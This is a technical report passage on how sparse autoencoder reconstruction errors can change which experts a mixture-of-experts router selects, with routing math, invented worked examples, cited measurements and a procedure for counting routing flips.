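# Router sensitivity as a confound when testing sparse autoencoders on mixture-of-experts language models

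## Background: expert routing, sparse autoencoders and the spliced-in loss

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as combinations of a few features, in the hope that people can interpret these more easily than the raw activations. Researchers often evaluate one by replacing the original activations with its reconstructions and measuring how much the model's text-prediction loss increases. This test is harder to interpret in a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only a few of its component networks, called experts, on each token. Two reconstructions with almost the same error can produce very different losses if only one of them changes which experts run.

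### The mixture-of-experts layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token called the residual stream. In each layer, an attention step adds information from other tokens to this vector, then a feed-forward network processes each token separately and adds its output. An activation is any vector the model computes along the way. In a dense model, each layer has one feed-forward network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer instead has many feed-forward networks and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

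*Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) describes the layer in a form that fits several current open models. The computation for one token with layer input $h$ has four steps, with room for a bias term that some other models add.

1. The router's matrix turns the input into one score $s_i$ per expert. Adding the balancing bias $b_i$, if the model has one, gives the *router logit* $r_i$ of that expert.
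2. The $k$ experts with the highest router logits form the *selected set* $S$. Only these routed experts run for this token.
3. Each expert in $S$ receives a *gate weight* $g_i$.
4. The layer multiplies each selected expert's output by its gate weight and sums the results, together with the output of any shared experts that run for every token.

$$s = W_r h, \qquad r_i = s_i + b_i, \qquad S = \mathrm{TopK}(r, k)$$

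$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, E_i(h) + \sum_{m} E^{\text{shared}}_m(h)$$

Wang and colleagues compute the gate weights by converting all the scores to probabilities, keeping the $k$ largest and dividing by their sum. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) applies the softmax only to the selected scores, as above. Both methods give the same gate weights because the sum over all experts cancels. In both, an expert outside $S$ contributes nothing, even if its router logit was just below the cutoff, so a small change in the input can make the output jump.

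Table 1 gives the dimensions of four current open models.

| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer | k | Shared expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 40 | 256 | 8 | one |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 30 | 128 | 8 | one |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | none |

*Table 1. Published configurations, not measurements.*

The figures for the two Qwen models come from Wang and colleagues. Their table omits Gemma's shared expert, which *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes as a separate path that is always active, so it is worth checking a model's configuration file before relying on a summary. The larger gpt-oss-120b has 128 experts per layer and also uses k = 4, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A token in Qwen3-30B-A3B passes through 48 routers, and an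 early disturbance can reach nearly all of them.

Four design choices matter for what follows. One is whether the gate weights sum to one. The formula above renormalises them over the selected experts, but a model can also take the softmax over all experts and use the selected weights unchanged, in which case they sum to the selected experts' share of the total probability. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports a share of 0.302 for the top eight experts of Gemma-4-26B-A4B and 0.182 for those of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so renormalising would multiply the weights by roughly 3.3 and 5.5. With renormalisation, replacing one selected expert with another that has a different score also changes the gate weights of all the rest, even if their own scores stay the same.

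Shared experts reduce the effect of routing on a layer's output. Their contribution does not depend on the router, so a change in the selected experts does not affect it.

The balancing bias is meant to spread tokens evenly over the experts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) introduces one bias per expert and adds it to the scores for the top-k selection, but computes the gate weights from the original scores. DeepSeek-V3 gets its scores from a sigmoid and normalises them over the selected experts. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) presents the same strategy with a softmax over all experts and no renormalisation, so one cannot tell from the phrase "auxiliary-loss-free balancing" how a given implementation weights its experts. The gpt-oss router also adds a learned constant for each expert, but this constant is not a balancing bias because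 it enters both the selection and the gate weights. In the notation above, it belongs to $s_i$.

The remaining design choice is normalisation before the router. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) describes how a layer in gpt-oss-20b takes the residual stream after attention, applies root-mean-square normalisation, scores the 32 experts, keeps the top four and computes their weights. The normalisation divides a vector by the typical size of its entries, which removes the vector's length before the router's matrix is applied. If an autoencoder placed before this normalisation returned every activation ten per cent too short but in the right direction, the router logits would be practically unchanged, whereas an error of the same size that changed the vector's direction could change them. Gemma 4's router has two further learned scale parameters, and anyone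 who recomputes router logits by hand has to include them.

A preliminary study in *Training-Free Halving* suggests that which experts run matters much more than how they are weighted. In Gemma-4-26B-A4B, giving the eight selected experts equal weights raised perplexity on WikiText, a standard corpus of Wikipedia articles, by 34.4%, while choosing the experts at random raised it by 2,436%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so these figures correspond to loss increases of about 0.3 and 3.2. The paper presents the study as directional evidence only, and random selection disturbs the model far more than a decent autoencoder would. Swapping one expert at the edge of the selected set should normally raise the loss much less, because that expert has a small gate weight. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Athmaram and colleagues put the gate weight of a naturally top-ranked expert at about 0.42. The other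 seven then average about 0.08 each, and the lowest-ranked expert can have no more than that.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder maps an activation $x$ with $d$ entries to a longer vector $f$, the sparse code, in which almost all entries are zero. The decoder maps the code back to an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original. In the standard form, which *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) restates in slightly different symbols,

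$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad e = x - \hat{x}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero, and $e$ is the *reconstruction error*. Each entry of the code is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training minimises the squared length of $e$ while keeping the code sparse. Older designs do this with a penalty on the sum of the code's entries. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, instead keep a fixed number of the largest entries and zero the others, which removes the need for a penalty. The average number of active features per token goes by the name L0. (The TopK in the name of this autoencoder has nothing to do with the top-k selection of a router.)

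The most direct measure of quality is *explained variance*, the fraction of the variance in the original activations that survives in the reconstructions:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $t$ runs over tokens and $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. Gao and colleagues report the same information as a normalised error, dividing the squared error by that of always guessing the mean. This can be computed without running the rest of the language model, which makes it cheap. It also weighs a squared error equally in every direction, whether or not anything later in the model depends on that direction, and a router depends on some directions and not on others.

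This report is about the router inside the language model under study, not routers inside autoencoders. The autoencoder may be of any type, including one with experts of its own. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), for instance, describes a design in which a small router sends each activation to one of several encoder-decoder pairs.

### Splicing and the faithfulness metrics

To find out whether the reconstruction preserves what the model needs, one has to run the model on it. *Splicing* means replacing an activation with its reconstruction during the forward pass and letting the rest of the model compute on from there. The score is usually the next-token cross-entropy loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a body of text. A complete test needs three runs on the same text:

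- an unmodified run, with loss $L_{\text{clean}}$;
- a run with the reconstruction in place, whose loss $L_{\text{spliced}}$ is the *spliced-in loss*;
- a run with the activation set to zero, with loss $L_{\text{zero}}$.

The *loss increase* is $L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{clean}}$. *Loss recovered* puts that increase on a scale set by the zeroed run:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{clean}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}.$$

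*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses the right-hand form and states that an autoencoder that always returns zero scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. In *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for autoencoders, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) use the left-hand form with the signs of both the numerator and denominator reversed, which gives the same value.

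The *KL divergence* from the unmodified output compares the two runs more closely. For each token it is $\sum_v p(v)\,\log\,(p(v)/q(v))$, where $p$ and $q$ are the model's probability distributions over possible next tokens in the unmodified and spliced runs. The loss depends only on the probability given to the token that actually followed, so a splice that helps on some tokens and hurts on others can leave the average loss almost unchanged. Such changes cannot cancel in the KL divergence, because it is never negative for any token. This is useful with routing, where a different expert may happen to predict a particular token better.

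People call these *faithfulness* metrics because they measure whether the model still behaves as it did. Karvonen and colleagues say their reconstruction tests measure how faithfully the autoencoder preserves the model's behaviour, and *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) interprets a higher loss score as a more faithful reconstruction. But faithfulness alone is not enough. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active feature each time and explain nothing about the model.

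Loss recovered also has a weakness. Its denominator is the loss increase from zeroing the residual stream, which damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure. Yet with the autoencoder spliced in, GPT-4's loss was only as good as that of a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. In an invented example where the unmodified loss is 2.00 and the zeroed loss is 12.00, a spliced-in loss of 2.10 scores 0.99, and one of 2.20, twice the increase, still scores 0.98. If the zeroed loss were 7.00 instead, the spliced-in loss of 2.10 would also score 0.98. Two scores are comparable only when the model, the text and the location of the splice are the same, and the loss increase should be reported with them.

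In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on Qwen3-8B, a dense model. The results give a sense of what good scores look like with no router to interfere. Each autoencoder had about 64,000 features and used activations from layer 17. The reference versions in Table 2 had a training budget of 500 million tokens.

| Design | L0 | Loss recovered |
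|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 87 | 0.989 |
| BatchTopK | 174 | 0.991 |
| JumpReLU | 88 | 0.987 |
| JumpReLU | 179 | 0.991 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 86 | 0.984 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 171 | 0.989 |
| ReLU, sparsest setting | 112 | 0.977 |
| ReLU, densest setting | 2,004 | 0.995 |

*Table 2. Published measurements on a dense model, from Ghosh and colleagues.*

With fewer than 90 active features, the three newer designs score within 0.005 of one another. Comparisons between autoencoders often depend on gaps this small, and in a mixture-of-experts model a routing change could reverse such a ranking by adding only slightly to the loss. A BatchTopK autoencoder trained on only 5 million tokens already reached 0.984 at a similar L0, but by a strict matching test just 1.1% of its features had a close counterpart in the version trained on 500 million tokens. A score near 0.99 is therefore weak evidence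 that the individual features are the right ones.

In *feature ablation*, researchers set one or more entries of the sparse code to zero before decoding and attribute the resulting change to the missing features. Routing can affect any ablation test that then runs the rest of the language model. Two of the SAEBench ablation tests avoid this because they instead check a simple classifier on the autoencoder's output.

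*Feature steering* adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation, $h' = h + \alpha d$, where a positive $\alpha$ amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) applies this to the residual stream and continues the forward pass from $h'$, so in a mixture-of-experts model every later router computes its logits from the altered vector.

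## How a small error changes which experts run

An autoencoder's error changes which experts run when it gives an unselected expert a higher router logit than a selected one. Whether this happens depends on the error's size and direction and on how close the logits already were.

### The flip condition

For one token at one layer, let $h$ be the vector that the router's matrix multiplies. The router logit of expert $i$ is $r_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$, where $w_i$ is the expert's row of the matrix and $b_i$ is its balancing bias. A splice changes $h$ to $h + \delta$. If the splice replaces $h$ itself, then $\delta = -e$, where $e$ is the reconstruction error. If the splice happens earlier in the model, $\delta$ is the change in $h$ after the error has passed through the layers in between. In both cases the bias stays constant, so the router logit of expert $i$ changes by $w_i \cdot \delta$.

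Now suppose that expert $i$ belongs to the selected set and expert $j$ does not, so that $r_i > r_j$. Expert $j$ overtakes expert $i$ when

$$(w_j - w_i)\cdot\delta \;>\; r_i - r_j.$$

The left side is how much the disturbance favours $j$ over $i$, and the right side is $i$'s original lead over $j$. Barring exact ties, the selected set changes if and only if this inequality holds for at least one pair of a selected expert $i$ and an unselected expert $j$. With 128 experts and k = 8, there are 8 × 120 = 960 such pairs.

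A simpler bound follows from the routing margin $m$, which is the smallest gap among all these pairs. If every router logit moves by less than $m/2$, a selected expert falls by less than half the margin and an unselected one rises by less than half, so they cannot meet:

$$\max_i \lvert w_i\cdot\delta\rvert < \frac{m}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{the selected set stays the same.}$$

Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, prove this as a proposition and conclude that the same error can leave routing unchanged at one token but change the experts at another that is closer to a tie. *Modeling Expert Interactions in Sparse Mixture of Experts via Graph Structures* (2025) used the half-margin argument earlier, as a step in a proof. Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *ReMoE*, prove the same bound for router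 probabilities instead of logits. Anyone comparing published margins should check which of the two they refer to, because a logit margin of 0.04 in the example below corresponds to a probability margin of only 0.008.

The bound guarantees that the selected set stays the same if every router logit moves by less than $m/2$, but larger moves don't always change the set. For example, if all the logits rise by 0.5, the set stays the same even when $m/2$ is far smaller than 0.5. Counting the tokens at which some logit moved by more than $m/2$ would therefore overstate the number of flips. To count flips, one has to compare the selected sets.

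### A worked example with four experts

All the numbers in this example are invented. A layer has four experts, A to D, with router logits 2.00, 1.00, 0.96 and −1.00. With k = 2 and no balancing bias, the router selects A and B, and the routing margin is 1.00 − 0.96 = 0.04. A softmax over the two selected logits gives gate weights of 0.731 for A and 0.269 for B. The experts' outputs are orthogonal, each has length 10, and they stay fixed while the logits change, so any change in the layer's output comes from routing alone.

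| Change in the router logits | New logits of B and C | Selected set | Distance the output moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| B − 0.03 | 0.970 and 0.960 | A, B | 0.08 |
| B − 0.02, C + 0.03 | 0.980 and 0.990 | A, C | 3.79 |
| B − 0.0212, C + 0.0212 | 0.979 and 0.981 | A, C | 3.78 |
| all four + 0.50 | 1.500 and 1.460 | A, B | 0 |

*Table 3. Invented numbers. Effect of small changes in the router logits on the output of one layer with four experts.*

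Lowering B's logit by 0.03, more than half the margin, leaves it at 0.97, still above C's. B's gate weight falls from 0.2689 to 0.2631, and A's rises by the same amount, 0.0059. Each expert's output has length 10, so each contribution changes by 0.059. The two outputs are orthogonal, so the layer's output moves by 0.059 × √2, or about 0.08.

If B instead falls by 0.02 while C rises by 0.03, C's score of 0.99 exceeds B's 0.98, and C replaces B. The layer loses B's contribution, which has length 2.69, and gains C's, which is orthogonal to B's and has length 2.67. The layer's output moves by about 3.8, roughly 46 times as far as before.

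The change in the logits was slightly larger this time, with a length of 0.036 against 0.030, but this does not explain the difference. The next row of the table takes a change of length 0.030 and splits it between B and C in opposite directions. That change has the same length as the harmless one and still causes the swap. (Had B fallen by 0.01 and C risen by 0.03, both would have ended at 0.99, and the software's rule for breaking ties would have decided.)

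At the point where B and C tie, they have equal gate weights, and replacing one with the other leaves A's weight unchanged. The output therefore jumps by

$$g\,\bigl(E_C(h) - E_B(h)\bigr),$$

where $g$ is the gate weight that B and C share at the tie. The disturbance $\delta$ does not appear in this expression at all. A smaller error makes a flip less likely, but it does not make the jump smaller once the flip happens.

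The jump is smaller when the gate weight is low or the two experts compute similar things. If the outputs of B and C had a cosine similarity of 0.9, the jump would shrink from 3.8 to about 1.2. If the outputs were orthogonal but the gate weight were 0.08, the average for the seven lower-ranked experts in the Qwen3-30B-A3B figures above, the jump would be about 1.1. Whether such jumps harm the model's predictions is discussed under "Deciding whether a flip counts against the autoencoder".

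When a router selects experts using a balancing bias, two experts can tie on their biased logits but have different unbiased scores. The gate weights depend on the unbiased scores, so the newly selected expert may have a noticeably higher or lower weight than the one it replaces.

### Routing regions and their boundaries

Researchers have known about the discontinuity since sparse routing became popular. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, attribute the observation to Shazeer and colleagues' 2017 work on sparse gating. They add that a small change in the router's output can drastically alter its behaviour when the two highest values are close. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *ReMoE* (not the method of the same name above), give an example with two experts and k = 1. When the probabilities change from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51),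 the gate weights jump from (0.51, 0) to (0, 0.51).

These papers address training, where the jump is a problem because gradients carry no information about it. In *ProbMoE*, Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2026) write the layer's output as a sum over all possible selected sets, each multiplied by an indicator that equals one for the set in use and zero for the rest. The indicator is constant within each region of logit values and jumps at the boundaries, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists. Gradient-based predictions of a splice's effect have the same limitation. A first-order estimate computed on the unmodified run treats the selected set as fixed, so it cannot include the effect of a flip.

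Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, offer the most systematic account. They divide the space of router inputs into cells, one for each possible selected set. The layer's output varies smoothly inside a cell and can jump where two cells meet. Each boundary is a flat piece of the surface on which some selected expert $i$ ties with some unselected expert $j$. The distance from $h$ to the nearest boundary is

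$$D = \min_{i \in S,\; j \notin S}\; \frac{r_i - r_j}{\lVert w_i - w_j\rVert}.$$

This distance differs from the routing margin because it also depends on how far apart the two experts' router rows are. To take invented numbers, a gap of 0.04 between two experts whose router rows differ by a vector of length 0.5 puts the boundary 0.08 away. A gap of 0.06 between experts whose rows differ by a vector of length 1.5 puts it only 0.04 away, so the pair with the larger gap is easier to swap. The routing margin is easy to record and good enough for sorting tokens into near ties and clear decisions, but $D$ better predicts the effect of an error in an unknown direction.

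Tran Huu and colleagues also compare ties between two experts at the cutoff with ties among several. As the distance from a tie decreases, the volume of space within that distance shrinks much faster for ties among several experts than for two-expert ties. When they model a disturbance as a random walk that starts inside a cell, the walk leaves the cell through a two-expert tie with probability one. This suggests that a small splice error that changes the routing typically swaps one expert for another. A larger error can cross several boundaries and replace several experts. The theory assumes that noise is independent of the activation, but an autoencoder always makes the same error on the same activation, so its errors could favour particular swaps.

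They also show that the volume of space within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of a two-expert boundary grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$. If real activations also spread fairly evenly around the boundaries, the share of tokens that flip should be roughly proportional to the size of the error, when the error is small. Each flip does a fixed amount of damage, so the total damage from flips is proportional to the error as well. The rest of the damage, measured as KL divergence, grows with the *square* of a small error, because the divergence is zero for a perfect reconstruction and can only rise from there. Dividing a small error by three therefore divides the damage from flips by three and the rest by nine.

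In an invented example, the ordinary damage is 0.090 and flips add 0.010, or 10% of the total. With an error one third as large, the ordinary damage falls to 0.010 and the flip damage to 0.0033, so flips account for 25%. With an error one ninth as large, they account for half. Flips should therefore cause a larger share of the damage as autoencoders improve, even though fewer flips occur. This prediction is based on the geometry rather than on measurements, and it fails if tokens in trained models tend to lie away from ties.

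*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) shows that a small change to a router's parameters is unlikely to change the selected set of experts only under extra conditions on how well the boundaries separate and how the data lie around them. Without those conditions, a tiny change could affect a sizeable share of inputs, so theory alone does not settle the flip rate. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022) reports that trained models often route stably and that changes in routing do not lower the final accuracy much. Accuracy under attack is a coarser measure than loss recovered, where good autoencoders differ by a few thousandths, but the result is evidence against assuming that every splice causes many flips. Measured rates appear under "Counting the flips that a splice causes".

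Some designs avoid the jump. Tran Huu and colleagues blend in experts that are close to the cutoff, and Wang, Zhu and Chen replace top-k selection with a router in which an expert's gate weight falls to zero before the expert drops out. Neither design helps someone evaluating an autoencoder on an existing top-k model, because changing the router changes the model under study.

### Which errors affect the router

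A router with 128 experts computes 128 logits from the activation, so it can depend on at most 128 directions in activation space. These directions span the router row space. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) computes this space with a singular value decomposition of the router's matrix, then splits every activation into a part inside the row space and a part orthogonal to it. By linear algebra, the orthogonal part contributes exactly zero to every router logit.

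Labzin and colleagues remove one more direction by subtracting the average row from the router's matrix before the decomposition. They do this because raising all the logits by the same amount does not change which experts are selected. For n experts, this leaves at most n − 1 directions. The four models they examined have 16, 32, 62 and 64 experts, and all reached this maximum, with 15, 31, 61 and 63 directions remaining.

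If the activation has width 2,048 and the reconstruction error spreads evenly over all directions, 128/2,048, or 6.25%, of the error's squared norm lies in the row space of a 128-expert router. The part of the error that affects the router is therefore a quarter as long as the whole error, because the square root of 0.0625 is 0.25.

Direction matters even more for a single boundary. An error that points straight at the nearest boundary crosses it once its length exceeds $D$. An evenly spread random error of length $L$ has a typical component of $L/\sqrt{2048}$, about $L/45$, along any one direction. If the error is Gaussian, it must therefore be about 45 times as long to have a 16% chance of crossing that boundary, although it might cross another one first. Two autoencoders with equal explained variance can therefore affect routing very differently.

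There is good reason to doubt that autoencoder errors spread evenly, because router directions are not random. Ye and colleagues found in six models that the largest router weights tend to fall on the coordinates with the largest activations, with a correlation of about 0.6. Simple classifiers that received only the 2% of coordinates with the largest activations predicted the top-ranked expert with 38% to 78% accuracy, compared with 1% to 4% for random selections of the same size. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) likewise found in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that trained routers align with the main directions of variation in the data.

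This could help or hurt an autoencoder. Training on squared error favors accuracy in high-variance directions, and if the router depends on those directions, it may receive less than its 6% share of the error. But a small percentage error in a very large coordinate can still be large in absolute terms, and a direction with little variance may determine which of two closely matched experts runs. The only safe course is to measure the share by projecting the errors onto the router's row space. Computing $w_i \cdot \delta$ for every expert is better still, because the router's matrix stretches some directions in its row space more than others.

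An experiment by Labzin and colleagues shows that variance can be a very poor guide to routing. They reduced each activation to a small set of numbers, using either the router's own directions or the same number of principal components, which give the smallest squared error of any linear reconstruction of that size. They then used a linear decoder to try to recover the router logits from each set of numbers.

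| Model | Experts | k | Recall from router directions | Recall from principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 32 | 8 | 0.999 | 0.798 |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 0.998 | 0.669 |
| Phi-tiny | 16 | 2 | 0.989 | 0.405 |
| IBM shared-expert model | 62 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.589 |

*Table 4. Published measurements from a related setting, with principal components in place of an autoencoder: the share of the originally selected experts that a linear decoder recovers. From Labzin and colleagues.*

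In Phi-tiny, reconstructing the activations from 15 principal components, the best linear summary of that size, changed more than half of the expert choices. A sparse autoencoder with tens of thousands of features should do much better, so these figures don't predict its flip rate. They do show that minimizing squared error is a different goal from preserving the routing.

A good reconstruction is similar to its original, so it should produce similar router logits, but similar logits guarantee identical sets of experts only when the difference is small compared with the routing margin. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove that the distance between two tokens' router logits is bounded by the distance between their hidden states in the main directions of the data, plus a remainder. They confirm on five models that similar states have similar logits, and conclude that such tokens must use similar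 experts. However, their bound does not include the margin, so at a near tie two tokens can satisfy it and still differ in one expert.

The same paper gives a reason to expect differences between models. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a loss term for balancing the experts, the deeper routers are largely insensitive to a direction that all tokens share, so an autoencoder error along that direction should change their routing little. Trinity-Mini-Base balances its experts without such a loss term, and its routers show no sign of this insensitivity.

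### What normalisation before the router changes

The analysis so far treats $\delta$ as a change in the vector that the router multiplies. Many models normalise the residual stream first, so an autoencoder placed on the residual stream makes its error one step earlier. With root-mean-square normalisation, the router's input is

$$h = \Gamma\,\frac{x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)},$$

where $x$ is the residual stream and $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix of learned scales. A small change $\delta_x$ in the residual stream then produces approximately

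$$\delta \approx \frac{1}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\,\Gamma\left(\delta_x - \frac{x\cdot\delta_x}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\,x\right).$$

The term in brackets removes the part of the error along $x$, which changes only the length of $x$. The factor in front makes an error of fixed size matter less where the residual stream is large. The matrix $\Gamma$ changes which directions affect the router, so anyone computing the row space for an autoencoder on the residual stream has to use $W_r\Gamma$ instead of $W_r$.

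Because of normalisation, even an error outside this row space has some effect. Suppose such an error is orthogonal to $x$ and half as long. It increases the vector's length by a factor of √1.25, or about 1.12, and normalisation then multiplies every score by about 0.89. In the four-expert example, the logits of A, B and C become 1.79, 0.89 and 0.86. The order and the selected set stay the same, but B's gate weight rises from 0.269 to 0.290.

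The shrinkage can also change the order of the experts if the model adds a constant to each expert's score, such as a balancing bias or the learned constants in gpt-oss. Suppose C's logit of 0.96 is a score of 0.46 plus a constant of 0.50, while B's constant is zero. After the shrinkage, B's logit is 0.89 and C's is 0.41 + 0.50 = 0.91, so C replaces B even though the error has no component in the row space. The error in this example is half as long as the activation, which is large for a good autoencoder, and this kind of flip is probably much rarer than the direct kind. It is still a reason to compare the sets of experts the router selects rather than infer flips from a projection.

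### From one flip to later layers and tokens

Suppose a splice causes a flip for the 50th token of a text at layer 20. The layer adds the new expert's output to the residual stream instead of the old one's. Later layers add to the same stream, so the difference remains unless one of them cancels it. In layer 21, attention can carry the change to later tokens but not to the first 49, because attention in such a language model works only from earlier to later tokens. The router in layer 21 then receives an input that combines the original reconstruction error, the change from the flip in layer 20 and whatever attention has brought in from other disturbed tokens.

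*Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) tracks error in the same way for a model from which some experts have been deleted. Attention only passes on inherited error, while each mixture-of-experts layer also adds its own. To simplify the problem, the paper calculates each layer's own contribution from the clean, unpruned input. The same shortcut would be risky for a splice. Every router selects its original experts on clean inputs, so the calculation would miss changes in expert selection caused by inherited error.

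An error that does not affect one router can affect the next, because each layer's router has its own row space. Ye and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the next layer's top-ranked expert. The classifiers reached about 35% accuracy using the part of the activation inside the current router's row space, and 65% to 75% using the part outside it. The information that the current router cannot use therefore matters most for routing one layer later, and errors in it will matter too. There are also few directions in which an error would affect none of the routers, since sixteen row spaces of 128 dimensions each would fill a 2,048-dimensional activation space if they did not overlap. The section "Feature ablation and steering when routing can change" covers methods that edit activations in directions that leave one router's logits unchanged.

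*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) gives a condition that rules out a chain reaction of routing changes. If the accumulated disturbance stays within the safe distance at every router, the selected experts don't change, and the only errors are slightly wrong gate weights and expert inputs. The guarantee ends at the first router where the disturbance exceeds that distance. That router may select different experts, and if it does, the resulting jump increases the disturbance at every later router.

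Labzin and colleagues made measurements that suggest how routing errors build up. They replaced the routing inputs of several consecutive layers in Phi-tiny with a linear model's predictions, which disturbs the routing but leaves the rest of each layer's computation in place. Doing this in layers 24 to 31 raised the loss by 0.252, and doing it in layers 22 to 31 raised the loss by 0.302. These disturbances were much cruder than a good autoencoder's error. They changed the gate weights as well as which experts were selected, so flips in expert selection may not explain the whole increase.

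Even a low flip rate per layer adds up over the depth of a model. Assume that 24 mixture-of-experts layers remain after the splice and that each has an independent 5% chance of a flip for a given token. The chance of at least one flip is

$$1 - 0.95^{24} \approx 0.71.$$

A rate of 1% per layer would give 21%, and a rate of 10% would give 92%. If the splice came right after the first layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 47 routers would remain, and the 5% rate would give 91%. The per-layer rates are assumptions chosen for illustration.

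Independence is the least plausible of the assumptions. If certain tokens sit near ties in many layers, flips will cluster on those tokens, and the share of tokens with at least one flip will be lower than the formula gives. At the extreme, if 5% of tokens flip in every layer and the rest never do, that share is 5%. Flips that cause further flips also produce clustering, and they raise the average rate in later layers. At an average rate of 5%, the expected *number* of flips per token is 24 × 0.05 = 1.2, whether or not flips are independent. Over a context of 100 tokens, that is about 120 flips, and attention can carry the effects of most of them to the last token's prediction.

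This chain of effects also makes it hard to tell what caused a particular flip. A flip at layer 30 may come directly from the autoencoder's error, from an earlier flip at the same token, or from a flip at another token whose effects spread through attention. A flip at the first router after the splice is easier to explain if no attention step lies between them, because only the error at that token could have caused it.

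## Counting the flips that a splice causes

To count routing flips, an evaluator runs the model on the same text with and without the autoencoder's reconstruction and compares the sets of selected experts token by token. Rounding differences can distort the count, because they can change which experts run even with no autoencoder in place. The same pair of runs can also look mildly or severely disrupted depending on how the evaluator counts flips.

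### Running the comparison

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose the text and fix its tokens. The model should read existing text instead of generating its own, because two generated texts stop being comparable as soon as they differ by one token.
2. Run the unmodified model. For every token and every mixture-of-experts layer, record the router logits, the selected set and the gate weights.
3. Run the model again with the reconstruction in place and record the same quantities.
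4. Compare the two records at each token and layer. Ignore the order of the experts within a selected set, and leave out padding tokens.

The location of the splice determines which routers it can affect. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) uses autoencoders on the residual stream before a layer's attention step, so a splice there could change the routing in that same layer. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) trains an autoencoder on the summed output of the experts. The layer's own router has already selected experts by then, so the first router a splice could affect is the next layer's. Routers before the splice are worth recording too, because they receive the same input in both runs, so any flip there comes from numerical noise or a bug.

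Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 routers with 128 experts each, so storing every router logit as a 32-bit number takes about 25 GB per million tokens. Storing only the selected sets takes about 0.4 GB at one byte per expert. If space is short, one can keep the selected sets, their gate weights and the ten or so highest logits, which are enough to compute the routing margin. Storing logits at 16-bit precision isn't worth the space it saves, because rounding can turn a small margin into an exact tie.

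A *local* count takes less compute than a full run. It feeds the disturbed input to a single router and records whether the selected set changes, without following the effects into later layers. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) uses this design on specially trained routers that receive an extra state vector besides the usual activation. Removing the state's contribution to the router logits changed the top-2 set in 87.6% of decisions in a model based on SmolLM2 and 69.9% in one based on Gemma. The experiment held the activation and the state fixed and did not rerun the later layers, so these figures measure each router's direct dependence on the state, not how one change leads to others. Counting the flips that a splice causes requires the full run, because much of the splice's effect on routing may arrive through earlier flips and through attention.

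### What each count measures

The simplest count is the share of routing decisions with any change. For layer $\ell$ and $T$ tokens, with $S$ the selected set in the unmodified run and $S'$ the selected set in the spliced run, it is

$$F_\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\bigl[S_{t,\ell} \neq S'_{t,\ell}\bigr].$$

This is the layer's flip rate. Swapping one barely used expert counts the same as replacing all eight.

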